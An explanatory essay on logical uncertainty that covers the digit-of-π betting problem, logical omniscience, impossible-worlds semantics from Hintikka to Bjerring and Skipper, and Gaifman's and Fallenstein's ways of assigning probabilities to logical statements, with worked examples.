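# Impossible possible worlds and pretended randomness: assigning probabilities to logical facts and acting on them

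## Why an agent can be unsure of facts that logic already settles

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, including the output of a known computation. Someone who knows a formula for π and the rules of arithmetic has, in principle, enough information to find any digit of π, but can still only guess whether the googolth digit (a googol is 10¹⁰⁰) is a 7. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem as early as 1950. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have worked on it since, because standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty.

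In 1967 another statistician, L. J. Savage, illustrated the difficulty with a bet. Savage had helped to found the theory of personal probability, in which a probability measures how confident a particular person is. He wrote that a person who had to risk money on a remote digit of π would, to comply fully with the theory, "have to compute that digit", even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could be amended to allow for the effort of thinking, or whether any such amendment would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who quotes the passage, replied that the same problem arises with any logical consequence that nobody has noticed yet, not just with digits of π.

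### Probability over possible worlds

A possible world is a complete way things might be, in which every statement under consideration is either true or false. An agent spreads a total weight of 1 over the worlds, with no negative weights, and its probability for a statement is the total weight of the worlds in which that statement is true. For example, two tosses of a fair coin give four worlds (HH, HT, TH and TT), each with weight 1/4. Three of them contain a head, so the probability of at least one head is 3/4.

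Conditional probability describes learning. The probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

which amounts to throwing away the worlds where B is false and rescaling the rest. An agent that learns that at least one toss landed heads should give two heads a probability of (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3.

Expected utility connects belief to action. For each action, the agent multiplies the weight of each world by how much it values the action's outcome in that world, then adds up the results. It takes the action with the highest total. For example, a ticket that costs $4 and pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads has an expected value of ½ × $6 − ½ × $4 = $1, so an agent that values money in proportion to its amount buys it.

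Probabilities are coherent when they obey the probability axioms. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) gives a version of these axioms for statements: a trivially true statement has probability 1, logically equivalent statements have equal probabilities, and P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B). If A is trivially true, the last rule becomes P(B) + P(not-B) = 1, so an agent that assigns probability 0.6 to rain must assign 0.4 to no rain.

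The usual reason given for obeying these rules is the sure-loss or "Dutch book" argument, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It assumes, as Pettigrew (2020) puts it in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, that someone whose probability for a statement is p must be willing to pay any amount below p dollars for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true. Suppose an agent gives 0.6 to rain and also 0.6 to no rain. It will pay 59 cents for a ticket on each, $1.18 in all. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses 18 cents whatever the weather. Coherent probabilities never expose an agent to a set of bets like this. "Whatever the weather" here means "in every possible world", so whether a set of bets guarantees a loss depends on which worlds count as possible.

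### How logical omniscience follows

Logical omniscience is the idealising assumption that an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. In probability theory, it follows without a separate postulate when the possible worlds are the logically possible ones and the axioms of arithmetic are true in all of them.

1. A theorem is true in every logically possible world. The worlds where it is true therefore carry all the weight, and its probability is 1.
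2. If A entails B, then no world makes A true and B false. The worlds where B is true include all those where A is true, and since no weight is negative, P(B) is at least P(A).

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies the second step to π. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If B is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so A entails B, and a coherent agent must be at least as sure of B as of A, which means giving B a probability of 1. If B is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, and the probability of B is 0. Either way, a coherent agent cannot give B a probability of 1/10, as nearly everyone does.

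A coherent agent cannot represent learning a theorem by conditioning on it. Let T be any theorem and X any statement. Then P(X | T) = P(X and T) / P(T) = P(X) / 1 = P(X), so proving T changes none of the agent's probabilities. Coherent agents can still learn some mathematics. In Yuan's example, an agent starts with the usual axioms for whole numbers and later accepts that they are consistent, which cannot be proved from the axioms themselves. Omniscience in this sense means being certain of every consequence of what the agent accepts, but the agent can still doubt statements that can be neither proved nor refuted from its axioms. It cannot doubt the digits of π, because computing a digit proves what it is.

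The sure-loss argument also implies that a rational agent must be certain of facts that logic settles. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/10 to the googolth digit being a 7 and 9/10 to its being something else. If the digit is a 3, the agent will pay 9 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is a 7, and it will lose the money in every logically possible world. If the digit is a 7, it will pay 89 cents for a similar ticket on "not a 7" and is again sure to lose. The bookmaker needs to sell only one ticket and know only the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, call a standard of this kind implausibly strong.

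A bookmaker who had seen how a coin landed could take money from anyone who bet on it, and nobody would call the bettor irrational. The sure-loss argument treats a bet on a digit that logic settles differently only because the list of possible worlds includes some where the coin landed the other way and none where the digit is different. Pettigrew observes that the argument compares options across a set of worlds, so it shows that rationality requires logical omniscience only if every world in the set is logically possible.

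That restriction did no harm in the problems for which statisticians first used the theory. Pettigrew describes someone choosing between two hypotheses about a coin's bias after twenty tosses. Anyone who understands the set-up can easily see what each hypothesis implies, so it is reasonable to demand certainty about it. A first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables is in a different position when asked whether ((p → q) → p) → p, known as Peirce's law, is true in all cases. The formula has two letters, so its truth table has four rows. The student may well doubt the formula at first and become more confident as each row comes out true. A coherent agent would have been certain before filling in the first row. Pettigrew demands this certainty only of ideal agents, those with no limits on computation or storage.

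Professional mathematicians are in the student's position most of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues opened with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, which then had a good deal of evidence but no proof. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with the AI system Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) puts its length at around 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians then ran it through several checking programs. The hypothesis followed from the axioms before anyone had proved it, so a coherent agent that accepted the axioms would have given it probability 1 all along, and could have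 learned nothing about it from the evidence that mathematicians had spent more than a century collecting.

### Unknown inputs and unworked outputs

Being unsure of a digit of π is different from being unsure how a hidden coin landed. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs can still be unsure of its output for either of two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss that the person did not see, and they can learn the result only by looking. Or they may know the input but not have worked out what the program computes, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which they could do by thought alone.

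Most real problems mix the two. Suppose that someone rolls a die, adds the result to a googol, and feeds the sum to a program that reports whether the digit of π at that position is odd. Suppose too, for the sake of the example, that four of the six digits in question are odd and that the third is not. The die lands on 3. The probability that an agent should give to "odd" then depends on what it has seen and on what it has worked out:

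| | Die not seen | Die seen |
|---|---|---|
| Digits not worked out | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Digits worked out | 2/3 | 0 |

Standard probability theory covers only the bottom row, where the agent knows all six digits and its 2/3 reflects only its uncertainty about the die. In the top row, the agent gives each digit an even chance of being odd, so looking at the die doesn't help it. An agent with limited time is usually in the top row and can reach the bottom one by calculating the digits.

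### What it costs to compute

Calculating the 87,653rd digit of π is sensible today, since an ordinary laptop finds it almost at once, but it would not have been in 1853. *The Afterlife of Pi* (Samora, 2026) describes how William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, spent nearly two and a half years working out π to 607 decimal places by hand. Each new digit was harder than the last because it required more terms of the formula and greater precision in every term. Shanks expected no payment close to what the labour was worth.

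Computers have extended the limit but not removed it. *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi* reports that Yee and Kondo needed 94 days and 60.2 tebibytes of disk to compute that many digits in 2013. Others have since gone further, but the googolth digit is about 10⁸⁷ times as far out as the last digit of that 2013 run. Even a finished computation leaves some doubt. Disk errors stopped Yee and Kondo's program five times, they had to fix a bug along the way, and they spent another 46 hours checking the result by a different method.

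An agent can use expected utility to decide whether a computation is worth its cost. Suppose a ticket costs $5 and pays $100 if some remote digit is a 7, and the agent gives this a probability of 1/10. If it buys the ticket without computing the digit, its expected gain is 1/10 × $95 − 9/10 × $5 = $5. If it computes the digit first, it will buy only when the digit is a 7, so its expected gain is 1/10 × $95 = $9.50, minus the cost of the computation. Knowing the digit is therefore worth $4.50 to this agent. If the computation costs more than that, the agent does better to buy the ticket without computing the digit, and insisting on the computation would be the kind of waste that Savage complained of.

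This calculation used the probability 1/10, which a coherent agent cannot assign to a logical fact. With a probability of 1 or 0, computing would have no value, because the agent would already know the answer. Computing therefore can't replace probabilities over logical facts, since an agent needs those probabilities to decide whether to compute. It could try to work them out exactly, but that would take more time and computation, so eventually it has to act on a probability it has not fully justified.

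### Where the missing probabilities might come from

Assigning a probability of 1/10 and then reasoning as before does not work either. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum, illustrates the problem with a bet on whether the googolth digit is odd. The agent gives probability 1/2 to each parity, but one of them is logically impossible. In ordinary logic anything follows from an impossibility, including that the agent will win $1 billion, so the bet seems to be worth at least half a billion dollars. By the same reasoning the agent will also lose $1 billion, so the expected value is meaningless. To use its 1/2, the agent needs an account of what else is true or false in a world where the digit has the wrong parity.

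Giving each possible value of the googolth digit of π a probability of about 1/10, as Yuan does, also needs a defence. Yuan points out that the digit is not random, since it has one particular value. When Yuan wrote in 2016, nobody had proved that π is normal in base 10, meaning that every block of digits appears in the long run as often as any other block of the same length. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI proved that the irrationality exponent of π is 2, which means, as Cook (2026) explains in *Irrationality exponent of π*, that fractions approximate π about as well as they approximate almost any other number. But that does not establish how often each digit occurs. Even a proof of normality would establish only long-run frequencies, and would leave open what probability to assign to a single digit.

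Still, 1/10 seems right, and a person who felt almost sure of a 9 for no reason would look foolish. Number theorists rely on similar judgements. Yuan notes that, before trying any divisors, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near a googol.

Two methods are meant to justify assigning probabilities to logical facts. One is to spread the agent's belief over impossible possible worlds, which are logically impossible but which the agent has not yet ruled out. The other is pretended randomness, treating a fixed mathematical object as if it were the result of a random draw so that the agent can calculate probabilities for it.

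## What impossible possible worlds are

An impossible possible world is a logically impossible world that an agent's reasoning has not ruled out. A model of someone who has not computed the googolth digit of π can include ten worlds, one for each value the digit might have. Nine of them are impossible, but the person cannot tell which. The model represents the person's uncertainty about the digit by including worlds that differ on it. Philosophers developed the idea in the 1970s, mainly to describe what people know and believe rather than how probable they think things are.

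### Cresswell, Hintikka and Rantala

In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed that a person knows a statement when it is true in every world they still consider possible. If all these worlds obey logic, the person knows every logical consequence of what they know. Hintikka at first defended this result, arguing that someone who knows an argument's premises and would accept the argument on hearing it cannot defensibly go on saying that they don't know the conclusion. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, replies that some consequences are too long for anyone to read, so nobody would accept an argument for them. If the defence instead requires only that a proof exists, it reduces to the undisputed claim that the conclusion follows from the premises.

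The New Zealand logician Max Cresswell coined the term "nonclassical" in 1970 for worlds that do not obey all the usual laws of logic. He wanted to distinguish between statements that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. If the content of a statement is just the set of possible worlds where it is true, all theorems have the same content, and a mathematician who discovers one has discovered them all. Adding a world where one theorem is true and another is not gives the two theorems different contents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009), the use of such worlds to address logical omniscience dates from a book Cresswell published in 1973.

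Cresswell thought that words such as "not" and "and" have different meanings in a nonclassical world, so a sentence that looks like a contradiction can be true there without anything impossible happening. He compared this to calling birds "pigs", which does not show how pigs could fly. Jago argues that this gives the wrong explanation of ignorance. A first-year student who has learned the truth tables can recognise a world where "and" means something else, and can rule it out. If all nonclassical worlds were like this, the student would rule out every one of them and would know every truth of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), which real students do not.

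Hintikka offered a different account in 1975, in *Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated*, which Hintikka and Hintikka (1989) later reprinted. He now called the assumption of logical omniscience "obviously mistaken". As Jago sets it out, Hintikka traced the problem to four claims that cannot all be true:

1. An agent knows a statement when it is true in every world that the agent considers possible.
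2. Some agents know a statement without knowing one of its logical consequences.
3. A statement is logically true when it is true in every possible world.
4. Every world that an agent considers possible is logically possible.

Hintikka gave up the fourth. People do not work out all the consequences of what they know, so they have to take into account options "which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions".

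For examples of such worlds, Hintikka turned to Veikko Rantala's urn models, in which one checks a sentence about "everyone" or "someone" by drawing people from an urn. "Someone knows everyone" takes two draws, one for the person who knows and one for the person known. In an ordinary world, the urn holds the same people at every draw, but in an impossible one its contents change between draws. Suppose, in a variation on Jago's example, that there are only two people, Ann and Bob. Ann knows both of them and Bob knows only himself. "Everyone knows someone who knows everyone" is then false, because Bob knows only himself and he does not know Ann. Checking this sentence takes three draws. If Ann is missing from the urn at the third draw, one never checks whether Bob knows Ann, and the sentence counts as true. Her absence at that draw does not affect the truth value of "Someone knows everyone",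 so a person who can follow only two draws will notice nothing wrong.

Jago finds two faults in this account. Urn models change only how "all" and "some" behave. Every truth of propositional logic still holds in them, so they cannot represent a student who doubts Peirce's law. Also, in these models, a person's logical ability is the number of draws she can follow. A mathematician who proves one theorem that takes many draws would then have to know every consequence of her knowledge that takes no more draws, including unrelated results she has never considered.

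Rantala removed the restriction to "all" and "some" in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a division into normal worlds, where truth works as usual, and non-normal worlds, where each sentence has a truth value independent of its parts, so "A or B" can be true even if A and B are both false. A sentence still counts as logically valid if it is true in every normal world, so the laws of logic don't change. The non-normal worlds affect only what an agent knows or believes.

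### Worlds as lists of sentences

Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give a compact version of this semantics. Their structure has four parts:

- W is a set of ordinary worlds.
- W′ is the set of worlds that the agent considers possible. It can contain ordinary worlds, impossible worlds or both.
- π gives each simple sentence a truth value at each ordinary world.
- C gives each impossible world a list of sentences.

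At an ordinary world, the usual rules determine whether a compound sentence is true. For example, "not A" is true when A is not, and "A and B" is true when both parts are. At an impossible world, the true sentences are the ones on the world's list. The agent knows a sentence if it is true at every world in W′, and belief can be defined the same way.

An agent can then believe A and "if A then B" without believing B. For example, it might consider two worlds possible, an ordinary world where A and B are both true and an impossible world whose list contains only A and "if A then B".

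| | A | If A then B | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world | true | true | true |
| Impossible world | true | true | not true |
| Does the agent believe it? | yes | yes | no |

No ordinary world could produce this result, because the truth table for "if" makes B true wherever A and "if A then B" are both true. The agent has failed to infer B, but it does not believe "not B", which is true at neither world.

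The same method works for any set of beliefs. Halpern and Pucella recall an earlier theorem that, for every finite set of sentences, some structure contains an agent who knows exactly those sentences. The proof uses one impossible world, whose list of true sentences is the whole set, and makes it the only world the agent considers possible. So believing one sentence never requires the agent to believe or not believe another. A modeller can rule out contradictory beliefs by requiring W′ to contain at least one ordinary world, because everything the agent believes is then true in that world. The agent may still miss any of the consequences of its beliefs.

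Halpern and Pucella think that impossible worlds are the natural choice when someone has not worked out the answer to a definite question. In their example, Alice does not know whether some number is prime. Let the number be 8,633, which is 89 × 97. Alice considers two worlds possible, one where the number is prime and one where it is not, but only the second is logically possible. A rival approach, based on awareness, uses only the second world and adds that Alice is not aware that the number is composite. This represents her inability to compute the answer, but not that she considers it possible for 8,633 to be prime.

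It is hard to decide what else is true in the world where 8,633 is prime. If its list includes "89 × 97 = 8,633", Alice can see that something is wrong just by looking at the list. If the list omits that sentence, the modeller has to decide which other facts of multiplication to omit with it. Halpern and Pucella suggest that the agent often misses the impossibility because it does not look carefully at the worlds it considers. They add that earlier proposals, including Rantala's urn models, do not address how to generate suitable worlds even for an example this simple.

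The same question arose with the bet on whether the googolth digit of π is odd. In a Rantala-style world, nothing follows automatically from a contradiction, so the list can include the wrong parity without including the $1 billion win that ordinary logic allowed. But the semantics does not determine what the list should contain instead.

### Does it matter what the worlds are?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several positions on what kind of thing an impossible world is. Takashi Yagisawa held in 1988 that impossible worlds are as concrete as our own, which means that contradictions are really true somewhere. Others take them to be abstract constructions, such as sets of sentences, and Graham Priest treats them as nonexistent objects. For modelling belief, these positions give the same results if they provide the same worlds with the same sentences true in them.

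Different accounts of impossible worlds do not always provide the same worlds. In 2010 Francesco Berto suggested treating possible worlds as concrete and building impossible ones from them. On this view, a simple statement is the set of possible worlds where it is true, and an impossible world is an abstract combination of such sets. Hesperus and Phosphorus are two names for the planet Venus, so "Hesperus is the second planet from the sun" and "Phosphorus is the second planet from the sun" are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Critics objected that Berto's impossible worlds therefore cannot separate the two statements, though a person can easily believe one and doubt the other. Lists of sentences can separate them, which is a practical reason to use lists whatever one thinks worlds really are.

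### Too little logic or too much

If any list of sentences counts as a world, the worlds may be unnecessary. In the example with A and B, the only sentences true at both worlds are the two on the impossible world's list, so the agent would have the same beliefs if it considered that world alone. Jago shows that however many worlds an agent considers, a single impossible world listing the sentences true at all of them gives the same beliefs. A plain list of beliefs would serve just as well. Defenders of possible worlds have long complained that such lists record what people know without explaining anything about it.

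Jago himself answers that a model needs several worlds to represent what an agent considers possible. A list of Alice's beliefs would include neither "8,633 is prime" nor "8,633 is composite", but each is true in a world she has not ruled out. The model also needs several worlds so that the agent can give different possibilities different probabilities. This explains why there should be many worlds, but it does not limit how disorderly they may be.

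One way to impose a limit is to make impossible worlds obey a weaker logic, usually a paraconsistent one, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. Suppose an agent knows A and "if A then B", meaning "not A or B". In a paraconsistent world where both are true, either B is true or A is both true and false. The agent must therefore know "B, or else A and not A". Jago points out that almost anyone who knew this would conclude B, so the weaker logic makes little difference in such cases. The agent also remains omniscient about the weaker logic, since it knows every paraconsistent consequence of what it knows, however remote.

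Most people can make simple inferences but are not omniscient. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in a letter to Priest that he could reason about subtly impossible situations and that he rejected suppositions that led to blatant impossibilities, but that the distinction between the two was "just what I don't understand". In 2013 Bjerring's *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* made the distinction precise and proved that it could not be used to model such ordinary reasoners.

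Bjerring calls a set of sentences blatantly inconsistent if you can derive a sentence and its negation from it with at most one application of a standard rule of inference. The set {A, if A then B, not B} is blatantly inconsistent, because one step gives B. The set {A, B, if A then (if B then C), not C} is only subtly inconsistent, because it takes two steps to reach C. A model of a competent but limited reasoner should include subtly impossible worlds and exclude blatantly impossible ones. A world is complete if, for each sentence, it contains either that sentence or its negation. Bjerring proved that every complete impossible world is blatantly impossible, so no such model can use only complete worlds.

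The proof uses the truth tables. If a complete world never contains both a sentence and its negation, and each of its compound sentences has the truth value that its immediate parts require, then the world is consistent, because its simple sentences determine all the others. An inconsistent complete world must therefore either contain an outright contradiction or give some compound sentence a truth value that conflicts with those of its immediate parts, and one step of reasoning is enough to find that conflict.

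A student may need all four rows of a truth table to become sure of Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. To represent the student's doubt, a model needs a world where the law is false, but every complete world of that kind contains a contradiction at most one step away. A conditional is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false, so unless (p → q) → p is true in this world and p is false, one step produces a contradiction. Because the world is complete, it must also settle p → q. If p → q is true, one step from (p → q) → p gives p, which contradicts "not p". If p → q is false, its "if" part, p, must be true, which is the same contradiction.

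This result doesn't apply to incomplete worlds, and Bjerring leaves open whether they can solve the problem. A world that lists only A, B, "if A then (if B then C)" and "not C" includes neither "if B then C" nor its negation, so no single step exposes the contradiction. But an agent who considers only this world possible believes A and "if A then (if B then C)" without believing "if B then C", which follows in one easy step. In this example, the world avoids an obvious contradiction only because it leaves out that obvious consequence.

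Bjerring and Skipper show in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* that omniscience returns under the natural remedy of requiring each world to contain every easy consequence of its sentences. If a proof has a thousand easy steps, a world that contains the premises must contain the result of the first step, then the result of the second, which follows easily from what is already there, and so on to the conclusion. The same argument applies to beliefs under any theory of belief, including one without worlds. An agent who believes every easy consequence of its beliefs also believes everything that a chain of easy steps can reach, so any agent that is not omniscient must miss at least one easy consequence of what it believes.

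### Vague limits, steps of reasoning and open worlds

Jago proposed in 2006 to rank impossible worlds by how much reasoning it takes to reveal their contradictions. Applying an inference rule to the sentences at one world leads to another world that also contains the conclusion. If an explicit contradiction first appears at the 256th world in such a sequence, an agent who can reason that far will rule out the first world, while an agent with fewer resources may still consider it possible. One concern, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a proof's length may be a poor guide to how obvious its conclusion is.

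In later work, which Bjerring and Skipper discuss, Jago accepts that limited agents must miss some easy consequences of their beliefs. "Epistemic oversights are bizarre, but we know they must exist," he writes. But he holds that it is never determinate which consequence a rational agent has missed. He compares the problem to a row of colour samples that changes gradually from red to another colour. The samples must stop being red somewhere, but nobody can say between which two neighbours. Similarly, if a person knows the premises of a proof but not its conclusion, their knowledge must run out at some step, though nobody can say which.

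Bjerring and Skipper reply with the example of a simple artificial agent. It believes p₁, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃" and so on, and it can apply only one rule, once. The only easy consequence of its beliefs is p₂. The agent does not believe p₂, so there is nothing vague about which consequence it has missed. The example requires a complete list of the agent's beliefs, which nobody could make for a human being, so Jago's view may still hold for people. It is harder to defend for computer programs with known memories and limits.

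Bjerring and Skipper also object that vagueness does not explain competence. Suppose someone asks an agent about each easy consequence of its beliefs in turn, and it immediately answers "yes" each time. The agent cannot have believed all these consequences beforehand unless it was omniscient. Even if it is indeterminate which ones it did not believe, that does not explain how it could answer when asked about them.

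Their own solution lets any incomplete or inconsistent list of sentences count as a world, and judges an agent's competence by what it can come to believe. An agent can come to believe a statement within n steps if, at every world it considers possible, the statement is already true or follows from that world's sentences within n applications of the chosen rules. In the example with A and B, the agent does not believe B at first. B is already true at the ordinary world, and one step adds it to the impossible world's list, so the agent can come to believe B in one step. When asked whether B is true, the agent makes the inference and says yes.

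The steps add up, so if an agent can come to believe p in one step and "if p then q" in two, it can believe q in four, because drawing the conclusion takes one more. An agent with n set to zero cannot reason at all, and one with unlimited n can work out every consequence the rules allow. Bjerring and Skipper let the modeller choose both n and the rules. Their account therefore describes how far an agent could reason, but not which of the available inferences it will make. An agent may be able to reach any one of a thousand easy consequences immediately without having time to reach them all.

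Berto and Jago defend the use of impossible worlds at length in their book *Impossible Worlds* (2019). Their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives three arguments for including open worlds, which obey no rule of inference except the trivial one from A to A. First, if an impossible world can break one logical rule, it is hard to see why another could not break any other rule. Second, people can reason sensibly about what would follow if a given law of logic failed, and they seem able to do this for every law. Third, for any set of beliefs and any further statement, a real person could hold the beliefs without believing the statement, so there must be a world where the beliefs are true and the statement is not.

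The argument from belief shows that, for each inference, a model needs some world where that inference fails. It does not show that a competent person could miss every easy inference at once, so a modeller can accept open worlds and still hold that some combinations of them do not describe anyone who can reason.

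## Assigning probabilities to worlds not yet shown impossible

An agent that has to bet needs probabilities for its worlds as well as a list of them. *Impossible states at work* argues that, of the usual remedies for logical omniscience, impossible worlds are the best basis for a theory of probability and decision. The agent can assign probability to impossible worlds just as it can to ordinary ones, but it still has to decide which worlds get any, and how much.

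Savage's difficulty with the remote digit of π is a test for any proposal. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) restates it as the problem of representing uncertainty so that a person can learn from "mere thinking". Savage also wanted the theory to account for the time and effort thinking takes, so that a person could sometimes decide to stop.

### Possible as far as a person knows

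In 1967, Hacking answered Savage by replacing logical possibility with personal possibility. Something is possible for a person if they do not know that it is false. The probability axioms keep their form but apply only to what the person knows. A logical truth must have probability 1 only if the person knows that it is true. The probability that one of two incompatible statements is true must equal the sum of their probabilities only if the person knows that they are incompatible.

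This changes what counts as a sure loss. If the googolth digit of π is a 3, a ticket that pays if it is a 7 loses in every logically possible world. But someone who has not computed the digit does not know that it is not a 7, so the ticket wins in some worlds that are possible for them, and buying it is not a sure loss in Hacking's sense. Someone who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain does face a sure loss, because they know that exactly one of the two tickets will pay.

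Hacking pointed out that a person can know A, know "if A then B" and know how to draw the inference, and still not know B because they have never put the two together. They may then give B a probability below 1. Once they make the connection, "not B" stops being possible for them and the probability of B rises to 1, although they have observed nothing new. A coherent agent in the standard theory cannot learn by thinking alone in this way.

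Hacking's rules also allow someone to give each possible value of a remote digit a probability of 1/10 and decline to compute the digit, but they allow much less sensible beliefs. A person who knows that the digit has exactly one value must give the ten candidates probabilities that add up to 1, but may give 0.99 to 9 for no reason and divide the rest among the others. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) makes the more general objection that Hacking and others let an agent ignore an implication until someone proves it, but do not say what probabilities the agent should assign in the meantime.

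### A limited stock of sentences

Personal possibility depends on what a person knows, which is hard to write down. In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed limiting the agent instead to a finite set of sentences, which can be written down. The agent assigns probabilities only to sentences in the set, and only proofs whose every line is in the set constrain it. Its probabilities are coherent relative to the set if they respect everything these proofs establish.

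Suppose the stock contains A, B, "if A then M" and "if M then B", but not M. The obvious proof of B from the other three sentences goes through M, so it does not count. The agent can therefore be certain of A and of both conditionals while giving B a probability of 1/2. If it then adds M to the stock, M must have probability 1 by the first conditional, and so must B by the second. The agent has learned B by thinking of an intermediate step, as a mathematician may settle a conjecture by finding the right lemma.

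The same limit explains why an agent may be unsure of a distant digit of π. Calculating the digit involves many intermediate results, and a small stock leaves most of them out. An agent can save effort by keeping its stock small.

However, limiting the sentences in an agent's stock does not quite limit the effort required of it. A coherent agent must act as if it had found every proof its stock permits, and a stock of a million sentences may contain a proof that is hundreds of thousands of lines long. Gaifman's conditions, like Hacking's, also allow many probability assignments. Before M joins the stock, B could have a probability of 1/2, 1/100 or anything else.

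### Counting the worlds that are left

In 2012 Benja Fallenstein, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, described a space of impossible possible worlds with a definite weight for each one. Fallenstein had been reading Gaifman, and the construction also starts from a finite stock:

1. Choose a finite set of sentences, such as every sentence of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) below a certain length.
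2. List every way of marking each sentence true or false. Each complete set of marks is a world, so n sentences give 2ⁿ worlds.
3. Generate the first N theorems of Peano arithmetic, and delete a world if one of them states that its combination of marks is false.
4. Give every remaining world the same weight.

The probability of a sentence is then the share of the remaining worlds that mark it true. Fallenstein noted that the agent gets the same result if it starts with equal weights on all 2ⁿ worlds and conditions on the deletions. Learning a theorem therefore works like learning how a coin landed. As long as the axioms are true, no theorem can delete the world that marks every sentence correctly, so that world always keeps some weight.

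A stock of three sentences, A, B and "if A then B", is small enough to work through by hand. It gives eight worlds:

| World | A | B | If A then B | What deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | nothing |
| 2 | true | true | false | truth tables |
| 3 | true | false | true | truth tables |
| 4 | true | false | false | proof of "if A then B" |
| 5 | false | true | true | proof of A |
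| 6 | false | true | false | truth tables |
| 7 | false | false | true | proof of A |
| 8 | false | false | false | truth tables |

Before any deduction, the agent treats "if A then B" as a third sentence, unrelated to A and B. The truth table for "if" then rules out the four worlds where the truth value of "if A then B" is inconsistent with those of A and B. If the agent proves "if A then B", it deletes world 4, where A is true and B is false. If it also proves A, only world 1 remains, where all three sentences are true.

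| Deductions so far | Worlds left | P(A) | P(B) | P(if A then B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Truth tables | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| "If A then B" proved | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| A proved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Proving "if A then B" raises the probability of B, because B now follows from A. It also lowers the probability of A from 1/2 to 1/3, because A can now be true only if B is true.

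The method also applies to the student who checks Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, one row of the truth table at a time. Suppose the student can work out everything in a row except the final column. Each of the four rows then gives two worlds, one where the law is true and one where it is false. The student starts with eight worlds and a probability of 4/8 for the law. Each completed row deletes one of the worlds where the law is false, so the probability rises to 4/7, 4/6, 4/5 and finally 1.

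An agent can use these probabilities to calculate how much further thinking is worth. Suppose it has proved "if A then B", so that P(B) is 2/3, and someone offers it a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if B is true. The ticket is worth about 67 cents, so the agent should refuse it unless it first finds out whether A is true. With probability 1/3 it will prove A, become certain of B and make 30 cents by buying the ticket. Otherwise it will refute A, which leaves worlds 5 and 7, where B has a probability of 1/2, and it will refuse the ticket. Settling A is therefore worth 1/3 × 30 = 10 cents. If the work would cost more than that, the agent should refuse the ticket without settling A.

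### What equal weights get wrong

Fallenstein needed weights for a decision procedure and offered equal ones as a placeholder, to have something definite to prove results about. Equal weights have several odd consequences.

One problem is that the agent does not learn from similar cases. Suppose its stock of sentences includes, for each of 1,001 numbers near a googol, the sentence that the number is prime. The agent settles the first thousand and finds about four primes, but proves nothing that connects them with the last number. The last number is prime in half of the remaining worlds, so the agent gives it a probability of 1/2. A reasonable estimate would be about 1/230, the proportion of numbers near a googol that are prime. Garrabrant and colleagues want a reasoner that knows nothing more specific about a claim to judge it by how often similar claims are true, and an agent that weights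 the remaining worlds equally does not do this here.

A conjecture with many known consequences also starts out looking very unlikely. Suppose the agent is considering eleven sentences, A and B₁ to B₁₀, and has proved that A implies each of the others but has settled none of them. If A is true, all ten consequences must be true, which leaves one world. If A is false, the consequences can be true or false in any combination, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 worlds. The probability of A is therefore 1/1,025. Part of this is reasonable, since a claim that implies a lot can be false in many ways, and confirming its consequences should count in its favour. The probability of A does rise to 1/33 after the agent proves five of the ten, and to 1/2 after it proves them all. But mathematicians had proved many consequences of the Riemann hypothesis long before Alpöge announced a proof of it in November 2026,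 and few of them would have put its chances at one in a thousand for that reason.

The figure of 1/1,025 also depends on which sentences are in the stock. If the stock contains only A, the probability is 1/2. If it contains all sentences below a given length, a change of notation can make some consequences of A short enough to include and others too long. A commenter on Fallenstein's proposal asked whether this dependence on the encoding could be "washed out". Fallenstein expected very strange encodings to cause trouble but guessed that, for any two fixed encodings, the difference might stay bounded as the limits grew.

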